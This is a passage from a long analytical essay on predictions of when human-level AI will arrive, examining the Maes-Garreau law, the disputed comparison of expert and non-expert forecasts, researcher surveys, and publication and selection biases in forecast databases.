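Six of the 37 predictors, or 16%, named a date within five years of their expected death. Three of those six dates were two or three years after the expected death, too late for AI to save the predictor. Across all 37, predictions ranged from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after, with the middle half between about ten years before and thirty years after. The median was two years after expected death because the early and late predictions roughly balance, so reporting the median alone could make the strong form seem strikingly confirmed.

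In their paper, Armstrong and Sotala repeated the calculation with 55 predictions and found that 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. They concluded that the evidence does not bear out the law. The extra 18 predictions are probably repeats by people already on the list, and if so, six of those repeats were hits. Ray Kurzweil, for example, was born in 1948 and has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, the year after his eightieth birthday. Each time he repeats that date, a count of predictions gains another hit from the same person.

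Good could count for or against the law, depending on the year. He was born in 1916 and would have turned 80 in 1996. His 1962 date of 1978 was 18 years too early to fit the strong form, while his 1970 date of about 1994 was only two years early. (He lived to 92.)

The result also depends on the assumed lifespan. Maes used the seventieth birthday, and eight of Sotala's 37 predictors (22%) expected AI within five years of theirs, compared with 16% for a lifespan of 80. Brooks reported that the predictions matched for everyone Maes had found.

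### How many would match by chance

Some predicted dates will fall near the predictor's death even if nobody adjusts the date to suit their lifespan. The table below gives a rough idea of how many, assuming that predictions by people of every age follow the lognormal curve from the test for clustering, with a median of 30 years.

| Age of predictor | AI before 80 | AI within 5 years of turning 80 |
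|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 8% |
| 40 | 64% | 12% |
| 50 | 50% | 17% |
| 60 | 31% | 22% |
| 70 | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 45% | 15% |

If a sample contained equal numbers of each age, 45% would predict AI within their lifetime and 15% within five years of their death. Sotala's 37 predictors gave 49% and 16%. The 22% in the paper is higher, but a sample of 55 would reach it by chance about one time in eight, and more often if it contains repeats. With Kelly's lifespan of 100, the curve would put 71% of dates within the lifetime, so the half that he found is, if anything, low. (His predictors were forecasting a different event, so that comparison is loose.)

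Sotala's figures support the law only weakly, and only in the group of predictions just before death. Nine of the 37 named a date zero to ten years before their expected death, compared with the five or six expected from the curve. Chance would produce nine or more about one time in twelve, and there is no obvious reason to pick a ten-year window before seeing the scores.

This calculation is weak because it relies on a borrowed curve and invented ages. A shuffling test would instead use the predictors' real ages and their predicted times to AI. The analyst pairs the ages and times at random and counts how many predictions fall within five years of the predictor's expected death. Repeating this several thousand times shows how many matches to expect if age and time to AI are unrelated. If the real pairing has more matches than all but a few per cent of the shuffled ones, predictors are probably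 adjusting their dates to their ages.

If three predictors aged 30, 50 and 60 expect AI in 50, 30 and 20 years respectively, all three fit the strong form. But there are only six ways to pair three ages with three forecasts, so chance would produce this perfect fit one time in six. On average, a random pairing gives one match out of three. A perfect result from a handful of people, which may be what Maes had, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

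Shuffling also keeps every predicted distance, so any general tendency to predict twenty years appears in the shuffled lists as well as the real one and can't be mistaken for an effect of age. In 2012 a reader suggested that Sotala use this test on the share of predictions that fell within the predictor's lifetime. Sotala replied that, judging by eye, the results looked roughly like chance.

Judging Sotala and Armstrong's graph by eye is risky because it plots the gap between the predicted date of AI and the predictor's expected death against the predictor's age. Even if age has no influence on how far off people predict AI to be, the gap rises by a year for every year of age, because older people have less time left. Under the strong form, the points would lie flat along zero. Sotala noticed that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes, and said this made sense.

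Armstrong noticed that fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely to place AI just within their lifetimes. This would happen even without the law, because a fifty-year-old who expects to live to 80 has 30 years left, which is about the median prediction. The graph in the paper also leaves out predictions more than thirty years from the forecaster's expected death. The same cutoff would remove 12 of Sotala's 37 predictions, all of which count against the strong form of the law, so the graph makes predictions look closer to the forecasters' expected deaths than they are.

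### Does the distance shrink with age?

The most direct test is the correlation between predictors' ages and their predicted time to AI, which AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports as −0.017. Older predictors expected AI very slightly sooner, but the relationship is negligible. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, or that its effect is very weak, or that something else is masking it.

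The strong form could hold without a correlation of −1, since people may misjudge their own lifespan or round the date. If predictors' ages had a standard deviation of 12 years and their predicted dates typically missed their deaths by 20 years, the correlation would be about −0.5. With about 55 predictions, the recorded correlation of −0.017 is compatible with a true value between about −0.28 and +0.25. That range excludes −0.5 but does not rule out a mild effect.

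If the calculation includes the forecast for the year 3012, this conclusion could be wrong. That one forecast would shrink a correlation of −0.5 among the other predictors to about −0.15, before accounting for the age of the person who made it. Ranking the predictions from nearest to farthest and correlating the ranks would remove the problem. Until then, Sotala's scores are safer evidence, because an outlier counts as only one more miss.

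Disappointment could mask the law. Someone who expected AI by 1990 and didn't see it may be both older and more sceptical than a student new to the field. If age made people wish for AI sooner and experience made them expect it later, the effects could cancel out. That is possible, but the law isn't much use for judging forecasts if its absence always has to be explained by an opposite effect of equal size.

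### Surveys of researchers

In later surveys, many people answer the same question at the same time, which avoids one problem with the old database. These surveys don't record ages, so the closest substitute for age is how long someone has been in the field.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports forecasts from 352 machine-learning researchers, collected in 2016, of when human-level AI would arrive in the strict sense, which includes beating human workers on cost. Seniority, measured as years since starting a PhD, did not predict their answers. In the paper's regression, respondents one standard deviation more senior gave a time about 10% longer, but chance alone would often produce a difference that size (p = 0.47).

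The margin of error runs from about 15% shorter to 42% longer. Whether that excludes the strong form depends on how much seniority varied. If a standard deviation was eight years, then under the strong form someone aged 33 should have said 47 years and someone aged 41 should have said 39. That is 17% less, just outside the margin, so the survey counts only narrowly against the strong form. Most respondents were also early in their careers, with an average of under nine years in the field, so few can have been close enough to death to feel a pressing wish to escape it.

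The same survey shows why a group average is weak evidence about the Maes–Garreau law. The combined forecast of 45 years roughly fits the law for a researcher in their early thirties with a lifespan of 80. But respondents who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, and differences in life expectancy can't explain a 44-year gap.

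Grace (2022) released the data from a repeat of the survey, and a reader plotted the answers against years of experience. There was little or no correlation, and if anything, more experienced researchers named slightly later dates, the opposite of what the law predicts. Another reader, who doesn't believe the law, calculated how the date should have changed since 2016 if forecasters always place AI just after their careers. Assuming the new respondents were about as old as the earlier ones, it should have moved six years, from 2061 to 2067, but the new survey's date was 2059.

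This argument only works because most of the respondents were new. If the same people had answered both times, someone who believed the strong form would expect the date to stay at 2061, since a person's expected date of death doesn't move later just because six years have passed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the date moved 13 years earlier in the following year's survey, which no plausible change in respondents' ages could explain.

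### A technology that would save the predictor

AI Impacts has a reservation about all these tests. If people shift their predicted dates because they want to avoid death, the effect should be strongest for technologies that might prevent it, such as uploading or the Singularity. Human-level AI does not prevent death directly, so Maes could have been right about uploading even though the law fails for AI.

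The distinction is less clear for the people Maes was talking about. According to Kelly on The Technium, they all agreed that the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop uploading immediately. Anyone who believed this and predicted when advanced AI would arrive was also predicting roughly when they could escape death. A better test would identify the people in the database who held this belief and check whether their predictions track their ages while everyone else's don't. But only 37 predictors have known ages, so there may be too few believers among them to tell.

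Evidence from people who take such hopes seriously gives the law mixed support at best. In a 2011 survey of readers of LessWrong, an online forum where uploading and the Singularity are common topics, the median date for the Singularity was 2080. Anyone older than 11 when they answered would be over 80 by then, so at least half of those who gave a date put the Singularity beyond an ordinary lifespan. Some of them may still have hoped to see it because they expected medicine to keep them alive much longer.

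The forum's 2014 survey included a question about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* (Brain Preservation Foundation) reports that respondents older than the median age of 26 gave it a median 7% chance of working, while younger respondents gave it 12%. Overall, the correlation between age and the estimated chance was −0.16. The correlation should have been positive if the approach of death made people more hopeful about technologies that could save them. However, most respondents were in their twenties, and we may not be able to infer much about how people think at 70 from a difference between people of 22 and 32.

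AI Impacts treats the law's failure as evidence against wishful thinking strongly influencing AI forecasts, because the law is an easily checked case of it. That is reasonable for the wish to live until AI arrives and the wish to retire before the predicted date, since either would have made older forecasters predict shorter waits. But people can have other wishes about AI that are unrelated to their age. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. A positive result would be hard to interpret, though, since someone impressed by recent progress might reasonably expect both.

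## Do experts and non-experts give different dates?

Armstrong and Sotala divided their 95 dated predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, and expected the experts to perform better. Experts were meant to be people with a background in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development, while non-experts were journalists, writers and amateurs.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They called the graphs for the two groups "almost identical" and took this as a strong hint that both were guessing in similar ways. They wrote that there seemed to be no such thing as an "AI expert" for predicting when AI will arrive.

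The 95 predictions are weak evidence for that conclusion, because with groups of these sizes the five-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points. Non-experts in general might have favoured the band by anywhere from 15 points less than experts to 25 points more.

The graphs also differed slightly for predictions further into the future. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong noted that the non-experts' graph had no bump at 50 years and that non-experts were more likely to put AI over 75 years away. Non-experts made about a third of all the predictions, but four of the seven for dates after 2100. If both groups were equally likely to predict such late dates, non-experts would still make at least four of the seven about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of a difference.

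### Forecasts without feedback

Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. The psychologist James Shanteau had listed the features of tasks that experts do well or badly. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break the problem into parts and when they soon get feedback on whether they were right. In a 2012 Singularity Summit talk on his and Sotala's results, Armstrong described feedback as "towering above all else" on the list.

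A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year and can check each one within days. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may retire before the date arrives, and has no earlier case to learn from. Of the ten task features that Shanteau linked to good expert performance, Armstrong and Sotala thought only one clearly favoured AI forecasters, which was that people expect some errors.

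This is a good reason to doubt experts' accuracy, but it doesn't imply that they will give the same dates as journalists. Experts could all be too optimistic, or all too cautious, when outsiders are not. A clear difference between the two graphs would therefore also have been compatible with the argument, so the match adds little support for it.

In their 2017 survey paper, Grace and colleagues offered some grounds for optimism about expert forecasts. They accept that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable and cite a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But over longer periods, progress has been very regular in computer hardware, genomics, solar energy and some parts of AI, such as game-playing and computer vision, and experts could use those trends. Combining many people's forecasts can also give a much better result than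 picking one person's at random. The survey also asked about smaller milestones, many of which respondents expected within ten years, so the answers would eventually show which experts had been reliable.

Trends only help if the forecaster can connect them to human-level AI. In his talk, Armstrong complained that many people predict when computers will match some property of the brain but skip the difficult part of explaining how to get from such a computer to AI.

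### A column about methods

In May 2016, Katja Grace reported that the 2012 comparison had not separated experts from non-experts. The public database had no column for expertise. When a reader asked how she had noticed, Grace couldn't remember, but guessed that she had wanted to repeat the comparison on AI Impacts' edited list and couldn't find the column.

The database did have Sotala's column of labels for how each predictor had arrived at a date. In that column, 62 predictions had the label "expert authority" and 33 did not, exactly matching the sizes of the paper's two groups. Grace found no other column that could plausibly have recorded expertise, and Sotala suggested that the paper must have used this one to separate experts from non-experts.

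In the paper, "expert authority" describes how a prediction was made, regardless of who made it, so Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Experts who used a model or an argument received a different label, and the paper counted them as "non-experts".

| | Counted as experts (62) | Counted as non-experts (33) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field | Gave a date without reasons | Gave a model or an argument |
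| People outside the field | Relied on experts | Relied on something else |
| Examples that Grace thought misplaced | Nick Bostrom, Brad Darrach | Ben Goertzel, Marcus Hutter, Kevin Warwick |

Hutter developed a mathematical theory of general intelligence, and Goertzel and Warwick have worked in AI for decades, but all three counted as non-experts.

The five people with repeat entries (Brooks, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Good and Moravec) were in both groups, because each made at least one prediction with the label and one without it. Groups that share members tend to look alike, but Grace didn't think these entries were the main problem because there were so few of them.

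The effect of the wrong labels depends on how many there were. Grace saw about ten obviously dubious ones, and said another 30 entries were dubious for other reasons. A true difference of 20 percentage points between experts and non-experts would appear as about 15 if five predictions on each side were in the wrong group, and as little more than one if twenty on each side were. With ten errors in total, the comparison is still somewhat informative, but Grace didn't think it was enough to say much about experts.

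The graphs show that predictions with the "expert authority" label resemble those without it. Grace wasn't surprised, because whether someone mentions their reasons on a given occasion is probably fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error. Sotala explained that a miscommunication had led to a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant. He was embarrassed by the mistake, but proud that they had published the data that allowed Grace to catch it.

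AI Impacts had known about the problem for at least eleven months. In June 2015, it was already describing the finding as "in doubt" because of errors in the analysis. Grace delayed the correction because she hoped to classify the predictors properly and repeat the test. She eventually published it without doing so, to stop anyone relying on the result.

### How the finding spread

Before the correction, the authors had repeated their finding and sometimes overstated it. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf in February 2013, describes the finding as little difference in "predictive accuracy", although the paper had compared only how far in the future people predicted AI would arrive.

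*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) again reported no evidence that experts' predictions differ from other people's. Ignoring dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. This shows that people disagreed about equally within each group, but not that the groups expected AI at the same time, since one could centre on 2030 and the other on 2060 with the same standard deviation. Ignoring dates after 2100 also removes some of the long-range predictions that had distinguished the non-experts.

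In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite Armstrong and Sotala for the tendency to put AI 15 to 25 years away, and warn that the dataset is limited. They don't repeat the claim, based on a flawed comparison, that experts and non-experts give the same dates, but they say that experts have no track record of predicting this particular event, which makes their forecasts hard to calibrate. This is close to Armstrong and Sotala's argument about feedback, which the spreadsheet error doesn't affect.

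### Four groups instead of two

The best replacement comes from AI Impacts, which sorted the people in its edited database into four groups by their apparent research areas and activities. The groups were researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who try to build machines with broad abilities; other AI researchers, many of whom work on specific tasks; futurists; and everyone else.

The table combines AI Impacts' medians for predictions made since 2000 with the shares that Armstrong calculated for Grace's correction. Those shares match whole numbers of people only if they also include predictions from before 2000.

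| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median minPY since 2000 | 10 to 25 years ahead, all periods | Over 75 years ahead, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers and futurists expected AI soonest, and the group labeled "others" expected it much later. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the futurists' median as 2031. It also reports that AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group, and by at least sixty years among the least optimistic.

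These groups are very small. Armstrong's percentages correspond to 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others, so the 13% in the last row is a single prediction. The median of 2101 is just as fragile because it comes from six people. AI Impacts uses 2062 for the same category when it compares the database with surveys, perhaps because it includes three earlier predictions.

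The 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers could also be due to chance. Even if both groups had the same underlying views, their medians would differ by at least this much about one time in eight. This assumes that they all made their predictions in about 2010 and that the predictions had the lognormal spread used earlier to test for clustering.

Another problem is that people made these predictions over at least 12 years. Someone who said "thirty years" in 2001 and someone who said it in 2012 named dates 11 years apart. AI Impacts didn't check whether the AGI researchers had simply made their predictions earlier.

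Comparing the dates that two groups predict can be misleading if the groups made their predictions at different times. Among predictions made before 2000, the median date was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists, and about 70% of the researchers named an earlier date than any of the futurists. But many of the researchers made their predictions decades before the futurists did, which AI Impacts thinks explains at least part of the gap.

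Armstrong's shares avoid this problem because they are based on how many years ahead people predicted AI, not on calendar dates. In his figures, AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put AI 10 to 25 years away. This makes it less likely that the gap in the medians comes only from when people made their predictions. But with so few people, AGI researchers would have a lead this large by chance about one time in nine.

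The 2012 result reappears when the four groups are merged into two. If both kinds of researchers count as experts, 13 of 35 experts (37%) put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 8 of 23 non-experts (35%). Merging hides the differences within each group, because optimistic AGI researchers offset their more cautious colleagues, and futurists offset the other non-experts. The merged groups differ more on distant dates, with 17% of experts and 30% of non-experts putting AI more than 75 years away.

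The answer therefore depends on who counts as an expert. Kurzweil, for example, built systems for recognising text and speech before he became famous as a futurist, so he could reasonably go in either group.

### Asking both groups at once

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same question at the same time. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked when a computer might match or outdo a typical person in most professions. He surveyed authors from two leading AI conferences, robotics researchers, and readers of the news site The Conversation, all between 20 January and 5 February 2017. The table gives each group's median answer for the year by which this would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening.

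| Group | Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts' dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI were more than twenty years later than the non-experts'. The non-experts also thought more occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, on average 36.5 out of 70, compared with 31.1 for the AI experts and 29.0 for the robotics experts.

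In AI Impacts' database, people outside the field expected AI later than researchers did, whereas Walsh found the reverse. His samples are far larger, so his result is unlikely to be due to chance. But his non-experts weren't typical of the public. They had just read an article about a program beating some of the world's best poker players, which also discussed the automation of jobs and linked to the survey at the end, and 85% of them had at least an undergraduate degree. The "others" in the database are even less typical, since they are a handful of people who chose to publish a date, so we can't infer from either group what non-experts in general believe.

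Walsh also suspected that AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than their colleagues do. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 72 of the 170 respondents came from an AGI conference, and they typically gave earlier dates than the rest. This supports AI Impacts' finding that the two groups' forecasts differ.

### Different dates and better dates

It is too early to tell which group is more accurate. The AGI researchers' median is 2033 and the other AI researchers' is 2051, so the AGI researchers will have been closest if human-level AI arrives before 2042. The other AI researchers will have been closest if it arrives between 2042 and about 2076, and the "others" if it arrives later. Even once it arrives, the closest group might have been lucky, or people who already expected AI soon might have been more likely to join the field.

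Armstrong and Sotala allowed that experts might be more accurate than non-experts even though the two groups' graphs match. That is possible only because the graphs show how many years away people predicted AI would be, not the calendar years they named. Two groups that gave exactly the same spread of calendar dates would be equally accurate, because they are predicting a single event.

If experts and non-experts gave the same dates, that wouldn't show that experts lack useful knowledge either. AI Impacts points out that laypeople may get their dates from experts. Darrach, for instance, presented the forecasts in his article as the views of AI researchers.

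After the correction, Sotala argued that the paper's broader conclusion, that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive, still stood because experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise is hard to develop in this area. The disagreement is strong evidence that individual predictions are unreliable, since if two experts name dates fifty years apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more. AI Impacts accepts that many individual predictions must be off by decades, but thinks that experts' predictions taken together may still be informative. None of Sotala's reasons involves a comparison with non-experts, so they don't show that non-experts do just as well.

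The 2014 paper includes one case in which an outsider seems to have beaten the experts. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a two-month, ten-person summer study at Dartmouth College. They expected significant progress on at least one of several problems, including how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, predicted that the field's optimism would fade and argued that computers couldn't handle the ambiguity of human language. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Dreyfus turned out to be right, even though the Dartmouth proposal should have been much more reliable by all reasonable measures.

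The comparison is not entirely fair, because Dreyfus could look back on a decade of results that the Dartmouth group didn't have. Also, neither side gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong was less generous to Dreyfus in his 2012 talk, where he summarised Dreyfus as claiming that AI had nearly reached its limit, and said that neither this claim nor the Dartmouth prediction had proved entirely correct.

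Doubting the experts' predictions doesn't make anyone else's more accurate. After reading Armstrong's August 2012 post, one person decided to ignore all AI predictions as "pure noise". Another reader warned that people who distrust experts usually fall back on their own predictions without noticing, and recommended allowing for a wider range of dates. Armstrong gave his audience at the Singularity Summit the same advice. When asked whether he meant that AI would come later than people thought, he said the uncertainty should grow in both directions, and that his own 80% range was about 5 to 100 years.

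## Whose predictions get recorded

A prediction is in the database only if someone made it public, and the collectors found it and counted it as a prediction. If predictions of early dates are more likely to meet these conditions than predictions of late ones, the database can show a pattern that does not exist in wider opinion.

A 1961 panel discussion shows how a sceptic can be left out of a list of dated forecasts. Muehlhauser recounts that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky tried to make John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, more optimistic about AI. Minsky was ready to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?", and said he didn't know what was going to happen. Minsky also said that year that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within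 our lifetime". He was 33, so someone compiling forecasts could turn that into a rough date, but they couldn't get a date from Pierce's answer. Claude Shannon told the panel about a chart on which the mathematician Ed Moore had placed computer scientists by how close they believed computers were to thinking. Pierce would have had a place on that chart even though he gave no date.

### Why early dates reach print

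AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. For example, the phrase "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", although most people probably don't believe it works. Authors also want their books and articles to surprise readers, so someone who expects AI in five years, or in a thousand, has more reason to write than someone with an ordinary view. This bias favours very early and very late predictions over those in between.

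Concern about AI's effects on society makes early predictions, but not late ones, more likely to be recorded. Someone who expects human-level AI in a decade has more reason to discuss those effects than someone who expects it in a century, and publishers are probably more interested in the more alarming book.

Even a mild bias of this kind could matter. Suppose the waits people expect for AI follow the lognormal curve used earlier to test for clustering, and a person's chance of publishing halves each time their expected wait doubles. The published forecasts would then follow a curve of the same shape with a median 47% lower. If the published median were 30 years, the median among people in general would be 57. If each doubling made people only about a quarter less likely to publish, the general median would be 40 years.

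### "By 2029" and "not by 2029"

Collectors can bias a database of forecasts by recording people who say AI will arrive by some year and leaving out people who say it won't. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet that none would (KurzweilAI, *A Wager on the Turing Test*, 2002). AI Impacts found that the original database treated this as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor.

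Yet Kapor made the formal prediction, which was that no machine would have passed the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil took the other side, with $20,000 at stake, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). They used Long Bets, a public register of wagers run by the Long Now Foundation, which requires both sides to put up the same amount, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. At even odds, Kurzweil's side makes sense for someone who thinks a pass by 2029 is more likely than not, and Kapor's for someone who thinks it is less likely than not. These positions match the definitions of minPY and maxIY respectively, so the bet provides one clear entry for each column.

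Adding Kapor to the original database would not have solved the problem. The database had only one column for dates, so Armstrong would have had to list him under 2029, the same date as the man betting against him.

The original database also contained several predictions of exactly 70 years, all from one group. AI Impacts infers that someone had asked the group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors entered the "within 70 years" answers as predictions and left out the rest.

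AI Impacts doesn't name the group, but it was probably a panel in the June 2008 issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. A blog post, *The Singularity* (2008), lists ten scientists and technologists whom the magazine asked about the Singularity, and says that only three of them expected it within 70 years. The magazine's report, *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), includes comments from the others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted it would happen in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought it unlikely "at least for a long time", and the psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in it at all. If this was the group, three people's answers were recorded as predictions of 2078, and Hofstadter's much later date was left out.

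The table shows how this way of recording would affect the forecasts collected from a large group whose opinions follow the lognormal curve with a median of 30 years.

| Question put to the group | Share who say yes | Median the collectors would record |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI come within 20 years? | 31% | 20 years |
| Within 30 years? | 50% | 30 years |
| Within 50 years? | 74% | 50 years |
| Within 70 years? | 86% | 70 years |

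The group's opinion is the same in every row, and only the question changes the result. If an interviewer asked everyone about the next twenty years, every recorded prediction would be for twenty years. In this database, however, the error slightly weakened the clustering, because the entries of 70 years are outside the 15-to-25-year band. AI Impacts says it has at least partly removed the problem from its edited version.

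Even a careful collector of forecasts can run into the same bias, because sceptics may never mention AI. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 include it in their books, so the median forecast in the books is about 2025, while the median for all ten people is 2050.

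### The collectors' circle

Muehlhauser's three main groups account for 46 of the 65 forecasts in the edited database, or about 70%. The earliest AI scientists made five (all before 1971), the circle of 1990s futurists made 18, and Kruel's interviewees made 23. Muehlhauser's page gives 29 for "other", but the correct figure is presumably 19, since 29 would bring the total to 75.

The futurists met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed the Singularity and transhumanism (the idea of using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing). Those who weren't on the lists regularly talked or wrote to several people who were.

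The people who assembled the database were close to this circle. Wang and Potter worked with MIRI as contractors, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, was very active on Extropy Chat. MIRI had also created LessWrong, the forum where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Muehlhauser suspects that most of the 65 forecasts are in the database because these searchers could find them easily. Someone with contacts in machine learning might have compiled a fairly different list.

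Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier, the neurobiologist Mark Changizi and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They gave dates because Kruel asked for them, so the wish to surprise or warn people matters less for them than for book authors. But Kruel is a transhumanist too, and he chose whom to interview.

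People in the same community still compile lists of this kind. *2025 in AI predictions*, a recent collection on LessWrong, includes a forecast that artificial general intelligence will arrive in 2026, "more likely than not". Such lists can help measure how opinion within this community has changed since 2012, but they can't show what the rest of the field thinks.

### Statements compared with surveys

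Surveys should be less affected by most of these biases. Answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, so people can respond without having a striking view or a cause to promote. They usually decide whether to take part before they see the question about AI, and far more people answer when asked than would volunteer a prediction. Surveys also include people who don't expect human-level AI by a given date.

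AI Impacts therefore compared seven sets of survey answers with statements by similar people in its database. AGI-09 and AI@50 were conferences, FHI is the Future of Humanity Institute, and Klein and Bainbridge ran the other two surveys.

| Survey | Main respondents | Survey median | Median of similar statements | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | +11 |
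| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2040 | 2033 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2050 | 2033–2062 | within range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2050 | 2030–2062 | within range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2056 | 2051–2062 | within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2085 | 2062 | +23 |

AI Impacts is inconsistent about the size of the gap. Its page on surveys and statements says that surveys give dates "roughly a decade" later, but also that public statements are probably less than a decade too early. The data support either description. The four exact differences average just under ten years, but if we compare the other three surveys with the midpoints of their ranges, the average of all seven is about six.

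The last row has a larger problem. For AGI researchers, AI researchers and futurists, AI Impacts used the medians of statements made since 2000. For "others" it used 2062, but its median for that group since 2000 is 2101. With 2101, Bainbridge's respondents would be 16 years *earlier* than similar people making statements, and the four exact differences would average zero. Both medians come from a handful of people, yet the estimate of a decade depends heavily on which one is used.

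AI Impacts counts Kruel's interviews on both sides of the comparison, which probably makes the gap in the first two rows look smaller than it is. The minPY coding could also hide part of the gap, because it makes some statements look later than the dates by which the speakers actually gave human-level AI even odds.

A cruder comparison suggests a small gap. Grace found that the median prediction in all statements since 2000 was 2042, while recent surveys fell between 2040 and 2050. The statements and surveys include professional groups in different proportions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing to publish.

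Armstrong and Sotala also found later predicted dates in surveys than in statements. AI Impacts objects that all of Armstrong and Sotala's survey data came from Michie's work, published in 1973, while most of the statements were decades newer. Using only statements from Michie's time would have widened the gap, but would have left very few statements to compare.

Surveys probably give somewhat later dates than public statements, as the theory predicts, but AI Impacts' comparison is compatible with any gap from zero to two decades.

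### Optimists who join the field

Surveys still have a selection bias, because most of them question AI researchers, and people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's forecast as the result of what they know about AI and other influences, such as a generally hopeful temperament. If hopeful people are more likely to become researchers, researchers will predict earlier dates than equally well-informed people picked at random. The same selection happens within the field, because researchers who think general intelligence is within reach are the most likely to work on AGI.

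Differences between the groups can distort the overall picture because the groups don't make predictions in proportion to their size. AGI researchers and other AI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, and about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at them. Around half of those surveys targeted AGI researchers in particular.

AI Impacts estimates that this bias makes the collected predictions too early "by roughly decades". It bases this on the gaps between groups, which are about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. It argues that the bias is probably no larger than these gaps, since other likely causes, such as wishful thinking, would widen them too. Part of each gap must exist because the optimists' departure makes the remaining group more pessimistic on average. But those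 who remain far outnumber those who left, so this effect should account for only a small part of the gap.

The evidence for this estimate is weak. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more about AGI, and AI Impacts concedes that this explanation is hard to rule out. Knowing the technical difficulties could also make researchers more cautious. The bias could then be larger than the gap, because caution would offset some of their optimism. The figure for outsiders again comes from a handful of people. Walsh's much larger sample of non-experts gave earlier dates than the researchers did, the opposite of what self-selection alone would produce.

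A better test would be to ask new students when they expect human-level AI, before they choose a speciality. If those who later go into AGI already gave earlier dates than their classmates, expertise in AGI can't be the reason. The bias should also be weaker in forecasts that follow an explicit method, such as extending a trend in computing power, because others can check the steps. AI Impacts thinks most AI forecasts depend heavily on personal judgement.

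### Effects on clustering and distance

A preference for near dates would put more predictions in the 15-to-25-year band without creating a spike there. In the earlier example, where each doubling of the distance halves the chance of publishing, the band holds 10% of opinions and 22% of published predictions. But the published predictions still follow a smooth curve, and 22% is below the 36% in the 2012 count. If twenty or thirty years is the ordinary answer, the preference for surprising views would lower the peak.

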